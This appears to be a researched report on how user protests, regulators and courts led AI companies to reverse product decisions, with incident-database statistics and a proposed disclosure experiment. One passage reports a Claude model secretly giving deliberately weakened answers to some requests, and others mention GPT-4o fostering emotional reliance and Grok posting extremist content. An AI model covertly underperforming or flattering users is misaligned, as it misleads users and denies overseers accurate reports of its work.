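OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that complaints quickly filled an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By August 11, Plus subscribers had GPT-4o back. Altman announced wider access the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat reported that this covered every paying tier and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that he later acknowledged the mistake.

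Lai analyzed 1,482 English posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person called the model a partner in a creative business, and a student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users wanted.

In April, public pressure had led OpenAI to withdraw a model that encouraged unhealthy behavior, but in August it arguably had the opposite effect. Wu notes that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but users demanded the older model back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. If that is right, a company will face some of its strongest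 protests when it tries to reduce users' emotional reliance on its models.

There was still a reasonable case for restoring GPT-4o. The restored model was not the flattering April update, and many of the protesters had practical reasons for wanting it. Suddenly removing a chatbot could also harm people who depend on it emotionally, so a gradual transition may have been safer than the original plan. The protest showed how much some people wanted GPT-4o, but OpenAI needed other evidence to judge whether it was safe for them.

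### A protest that failed

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). Many users did not consider 15 days to be plenty of notice.

*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. A smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that paying customers should choose their own model and asked for a permanent setting to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

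OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates the demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. If the figure was a share of all users and one in 20 paid, about 2% of those with access chose it. But even if all 21,000 people who signed the petition had been paying $20 a month and had canceled, OpenAI would have lost about $5 million a year, a small share of its billions in revenue.

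OpenAI also had a better substitute to offer than in August. It said the earlier complaints had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. The August protest therefore had some lasting influence on newer models, although OpenAI still retired the old one.

Lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason not to keep GPT-4o. Small reports several wrongful-death cases against the company that specifically mentioned the model, and keeping it could have led to more claims. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, so its importance is uncertain.

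Some users hoped to keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The most recent version still available in the API dated from November 2024.

### Reversals without an official order

The dispute over Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, involved far fewer people. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document where Anthropic disclosed that Claude would secretly give weaker answers to requests for help building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

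Researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours. They included Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. They mainly complained that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limit visible.

Anthropic kept the limit itself. According to its *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, flagged requests in its apps now go to an older model and the user receives a notice. Programs using the API instead receive a reason for the refusal. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction entirely.

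In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust than a hidden one because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it can't target requests as narrowly. The company warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests. The change was probably still worthwhile, because a researcher who knows that Claude has refused can use another tool, while one who receives a secretly weakened answer may build on a mistake.

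Anthropic had reasons to avoid a long dispute, although no regulator or court appears to have forced the reversal. It had confidentially filed to list its shares just over a week before the launch, and potential customers and employees were likely to hear the critics' opinions.

From July 7, 2026, Meta's Instagram feature let anyone generate pictures of a public account's owner by typing the account's username. PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026) reports that Meta included public accounts by default and did not notify people when someone used their pictures. Opting out did not remove images that others had already made.

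Screenshots spread across Instagram, Threads and X, and privacy advocates argued that most people did not understand the controls. Meta removed the feature on July 10. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Meta said the feature was "no longer available", but Lacsina reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that the company described this as a pause and did not say whether the feature would return. European regulators were already examining how AI companies use personal data, so Meta may have expected trouble with regulators if it kept the feature.

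A quick response can also leave the underlying problem in place. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Users and journalists shared examples, and the next day xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more carefully and monitor Grok around the clock.

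In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts. Outsiders could see in the published prompts that xAI had recently added an instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI deleted the instruction. Publishing the prompts made part of the system easier to inspect, but a system prompt doesn't show how a company trained its model, and outsiders can't easily confirm that the published text is the one in use.

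### When regulators and courts join in

The limits on Grok's image editing are harder to credit to users. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. The people in the pictures objected, as did campaigners and politicians. On January 9, 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people in this way for any user, including paying subscribers.

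Between those two announcements, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general announced another investigation on January 14. The broader restriction, unlike the weaker one, followed official action, which suggests that public anger alone was not enough to bring it about. The timing can't prove this, because complaints were also growing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the second announcement could still obtain sexualized pictures of real people.

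Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that new terms for business accounts would have let Meta use content from a business's websites to train and improve Meta's own products. After journalists and other users protested, Meta postponed the terms from October 30 to November 20, 2026, deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products.

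Meta then paused the terms entirely, by November 3. Around the same time, a Norwegian court temporarily suspended them in a case supported by 180 media companies, and Britain's competition regulator said it would investigate. The protests seem to have led to the delay and the narrower wording, but the court and the regulator may have had more influence on the full pause. The Norwegian order presumably applied only in Norway, so Meta went further than it required. Some of the businesses bound by the terms also advertised with Meta, which gave it a commercial reason to keep them happy.

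### Whose complaints companies hear

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and later attributed the decision to "a subset of Plus and Pro users", two groups of subscribers. Free users who missed the model just as much did not get it back. Reserving a model for subscribers is normal business practice, and OpenAI has to pay for the computers that run each model. But it also means the people with the most influence over a product may not be the people it harms.

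X first responded to the pictures altered with Grok by limiting the tool to subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse it and made them easier to identify, but it gave the women in the photographs no control over their own pictures. People who had never used X could still appear in altered photographs, and they could not protest by cancelling a subscription.

Users can influence a company even if they are few or pay it nothing. Anthropic changed a policy that affected a tiny share of its traffic because the objectors were well known and the company gave up little by conceding. Instagram's users pay nothing, but they could spread their complaints on Meta's own platforms, and advertisers pay Meta to reach those users.

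*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that users care how companies behave but have almost no leverage over them. That is true of one person acting alone, but these reversals show that users can have considerable leverage when many, or a few prominent ones, object to the same visible change. The argument applies much better to people who aren't users, which fits the slower progress of campaigns against systems that organizations use on people.

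People who aren't a company's customers therefore tend to need a court, a regulator or an organization with money. Norwegian media companies could jointly support a lawsuit against Meta that few individual website owners could have afforded. The plaintiffs in the wrongful-death cases had no subscriptions they could threaten to cancel, but they could sue OpenAI. Their interest in GPT-4o was the opposite of the petitioners'.

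A company can also agree in advance not to yield to public pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees and outside campaigners have protested it for years, but the contract bars the companies from ending service because of a boycott.

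## How often exposure changes a design

The best available figures on how often exposure leads a company to alter a system come from incident databases, whose editors and volunteers collect news reports of harm involving AI. In a count of 1,060 such incidents, a design change followed about one in ten. Prominent cases such as Project Nimbus and Meta's withdrawn Instagram feature can't show how common such changes are.

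### A count of 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines every complete entry that the AIAAIC repository received before December 2024. The repository is a volunteer-run collection of AI incidents and controversies. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the company or other responsible party | 541 | 51.0% |
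| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and changed a design in 109, a ratio of more than four to one. The statements include denials as well as apologies.

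Three researchers first reviewed the incidents by hand and recorded what had followed each one. They derived the ten categories from 200 incidents that had led to more than a statement. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then processed each incident's summary and the linked news articles. It listed who had done what, marked whether each kind of response was present, and supplied the evidence.

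The researchers compared the model's answers with human judgments on 20 incidents for each category. The answers matched 87% of the time overall, but in only 16 of the 20 incidents for design changes. If the model missed a change in one out of ten of the 948 incidents where it recorded none, about 95 changes are missing from a count of 112. The true share could be almost twice as high, or it could be lower if the model counted promises as changes.

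Xiao and colleagues also report that 28% of the incidents led to "reform", but this category is much broader than design change. It also covers discontinued products, removed content and new laws or policies, so it includes a company taking down a single fake video and Taiwan's legislature making deepfakes a crime. The narrower figure of 10.6%, however, probably leaves out some real design changes. Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles, which ended an "Assertive" driving mode, counts as a removal even though it changed how the cars drove. Adding every removal and discontinuation to the design changes would give at most 280 incidents, or 26%.

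These figures don't measure how often outside pressure succeeds. Some incidents involved no obvious design to repair, as when a Massachusetts man used AI tools to make fake nude pictures of a woman he was stalking. Other incidents were recent, and the company may have changed the system later.

The data also don't show whether design changes were more common in incidents with public outcry, because Xiao and colleagues do not report how many incidents had both. If the two were unrelated, about ten of the 95 incidents with outcry would also have a design change. A much higher number would still be hard to interpret. The model recorded outcry only when an article described a public reaction, such as a petition or a social media backlash, and a newspaper investigation alone did not qualify. Since the repository draws mainly on news reports, the comparison would be between heavily publicized faults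 and less publicized ones.

### Bigger and stricter counts

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,705 entries from three databases, including AIAAIC's. A language model read one news article for each entry and found some response in 6,902 entries (71%). Depending on the database, 20% to 25% of the entries the model then classified reported a restriction, such as disabling a feature or suspending a service, and 34% to 45% reported action by courts, police or regulators. Only 3% to 4% reported a denial or avoidance, but the news seldom covers companies that stay silent.

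The restrictions are more frequent than the design changes in the smaller study, but they include temporary pauses, and the percentages exclude the 2,803 entries with no reported response. Popchanovska and colleagues also recorded what the articles reported without verifying it. For example, the technology site CNET told staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. An article from January would have mentioned only the promise to stop.

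When the researchers had a second language model check a sample, 87% of the recorded actions matched the article. Most of the errors left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, which can make an announced action look like a completed one. Some records also name the wrong company. For example, an entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as killing his sons was labeled a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different tool.

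The study could also miss many repairs, because it generally used the first article linked to an incident, and a company may take months to retrain a model.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses in 2023. An official response is a public acknowledgment of the incident by whoever built or ran the system. The editors had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the reports met the definition. The others mostly contained remarks journalists had obtained from companies, or reactions from victims, lawmakers and other people.

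Xiao and colleagues would have counted many of those remarks as statements, which partly explains why one study found 541 and the other found five. The five official responses expressed an intention to improve but gave no useful detail about what would change. A company may still have repaired its system without explaining how.

Knowing who was responsible didn't guarantee a response either. Cases where one organization had both built and run the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases where nobody knew who was responsible, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9% of incidents and 29% of those with a tagged response. The responses in these cases came from people such as parents and legislators, who had no control over the software.

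### Which audits lead to visible change

Systematic audits may do better than the average complaint. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audits published between 2018 and 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and government agencies. They found that journalism had the greatest impact. Among academic audits, those that publicly named their targets and were then taken up by the press, activists and regulators tended to bring about the most visible changes.

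Some audits ended the use of a dataset. Researchers withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image-recognition software, after an academic audit of its contents. Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after an investigation by the Financial Times.

Birhane and colleagues also found that audits had more impact when they were specific about the target and the change they wanted. Critics of the HireVue audit complained that it was too general to support any specific allegation or demand. A company can more easily ignore a report on bias in hiring than a request to remove one feature from one product.

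The ranking of auditors is less certain, because Birhane and colleagues did not sample every group in the same way. For journalism, they examined two of the most prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup. Academia would also look very effective if Gender Shades and one other famous audit represented the whole field. Consultants and some law firms keep their clients' affairs confidential, so a repair they prompted might never become public. Academic work may take years to have a visible effect. The advice to be specific is plausible, but specific demands may also succeed more often because they concern faults that are easier to fix.

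### Why the counts can't show cause

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need to know what companies would have done without it. The incident databases don't show this, because a fault that a company finds and repairs quietly usually doesn't reach the news. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that retraining, internal testing and changes to monitoring mostly stay in company records. This hides repairs to exposed systems too, so it isn't clear whether the missing information makes exposure look more or less effective.

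Some repairs, such as IBM's quick one after Gender Shades, may already have been under way before the problem was exposed. A change that follows an audit may also be a response to other critics. One article in the databases describes a study in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice to researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. The article also reports that OpenAI was changing how ChatGPT answered personal questions, but attributes this to wider criticism, not to the study.

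The study of 40 campaigns against algorithms may overstate the success rate, because choosing well-documented cases can inflate it. Even a record of every campaign could mislead, because outsiders choose which faults to campaign about.

Suppose that pressure always raises the chance of a repair by ten percentage points, from 40% to 50% for easy faults and from 10% to 20% for hard ones. Outsiders prefer easy faults, where they can demand a specific remedy. They campaign on 300 faults and leave another 300 alone.

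| | Easy faults repaired | Hard faults repaired | All faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Without pressure | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that pressure adds 20 points, twice its real effect. Comparing totals can also understate the effect. If outsiders campaigned about 200 hard faults and 100 easy ones, companies would repair 30% of those faults and 30% of the rest, so pressure would seem to have no effect.

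Comparing faults that are equally hard to fix would show accurately how often exposure changes a design. However, outsiders seldom know how hard a fix is, and a company under criticism has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

### New York's hiring-audit law

A law that makes every company publish its results could avoid some of these problems, because journalists would no longer decide which systems to expose. New York City's Local Law 144 came close to testing this. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

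An audit under Local Law 144 compares how often a tool favors people of each sex and racial group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to repair or stop using a tool that does badly. Other discrimination laws still apply, so publishing a bad result could lead to a lawsuit.

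For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. Some of the others may not have used automated tools. Employers could also decide that their tools fell outside the law, for instance because the software's score did not outweigh every other factor in the decision. Two companies using the same software could have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, which is the uncertainty the paper's title refers to.

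By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some Fortune 500 companies may not have had to publish an audit, but an industry report had found that more than 98% of them used software to track applicants, often with automated features.

The published results looked good, with 96% of the impact ratios in the earlier study's reports above 0.8. But employers with worse results had a reason to keep them private, because a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year.

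Missing data may have hidden other disparities. Suppose, in the example above, another 50 women did not state their sex and only ten of them advanced. The women's true rate would be 50 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

It is also hard to tell whether any tool has improved. The city has no public archive of the audits, and some employers or auditors put each new report at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier result. Employers usually lease the tool from a vendor, so although they have to publish the audit, they can't retrain the model. They can only complain to the vendor or stop using the tool.

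Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid automated tools altogether, even without enforcement. That change doesn't show that hiring became fairer.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*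 that the city has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when companies can decide whether it applies to them. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of publication, because most employers never published a result. A better test would require all users of a tool to report, keep every year's results in one place, and include the vendor. Researchers could then see whether tools with bad scores improved faster than the rest.

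### An experiment with disclosure

A randomized experiment could measure the effect more directly. Auditors would test many deployed systems in the same way and collect comparable faults, such as customer-service chatbots giving worse help to people with foreign names. They would report every fault privately to the company responsible, then toss a coin to decide whether to also publish the result under the company's name.

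Ninety days later, the auditors would repeat the tests, using both the original cases and new ones the company had not seen. They would count a repair only if the disparity had shrunk by an amount fixed in advance. The people running the second test should not know which faults had been published. Because the published faults were chosen at random, faults that are easy or hard to fix should be spread about evenly between the groups.

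The experiment would have to be large. If companies repaired 10% of the faults after a private report and 20% after publication, auditors would need about 200 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each fault should also come from a different company, because a company embarrassed by one published fault might hurry to repair the others. Only a few companies build the most capable chatbots, so auditors would probably have to study more common systems, such as hiring tools or shopping assistants.

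A private report also carries some threat of publicity, since the company knows the auditors could go to the press. The experiment would therefore measure only what publication adds to a private warning. To find out how many faults the company would have fixed without any report, the auditors would need a third group that they reported to nobody.

That third group would be very hard to justify, because the auditors would knowingly leave people exposed to harm that an email might have stopped. Even the private group raises an ethical problem, because customers who receive worse help would go on trusting the chatbot while the auditors kept quiet for the sake of the experiment. Publishing can also do harm if it shows criminals how to exploit a fault.

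Auditors could reduce these risks by randomizing the date of publication. They would tell every company at once, publish half of the results immediately, and publish the other half 90 days later, after the second test. A delay of that length would not be unusual in security research. The auditors would exclude faults that could cause serious injury or help criminals, and an independent ethics board could order early publication if a fault proved more harmful than expected. Because every fault in the experiment would be public after 90 days, the results could show whether publicity speeds up repairs, but not how many companies would eventually have made them without it.
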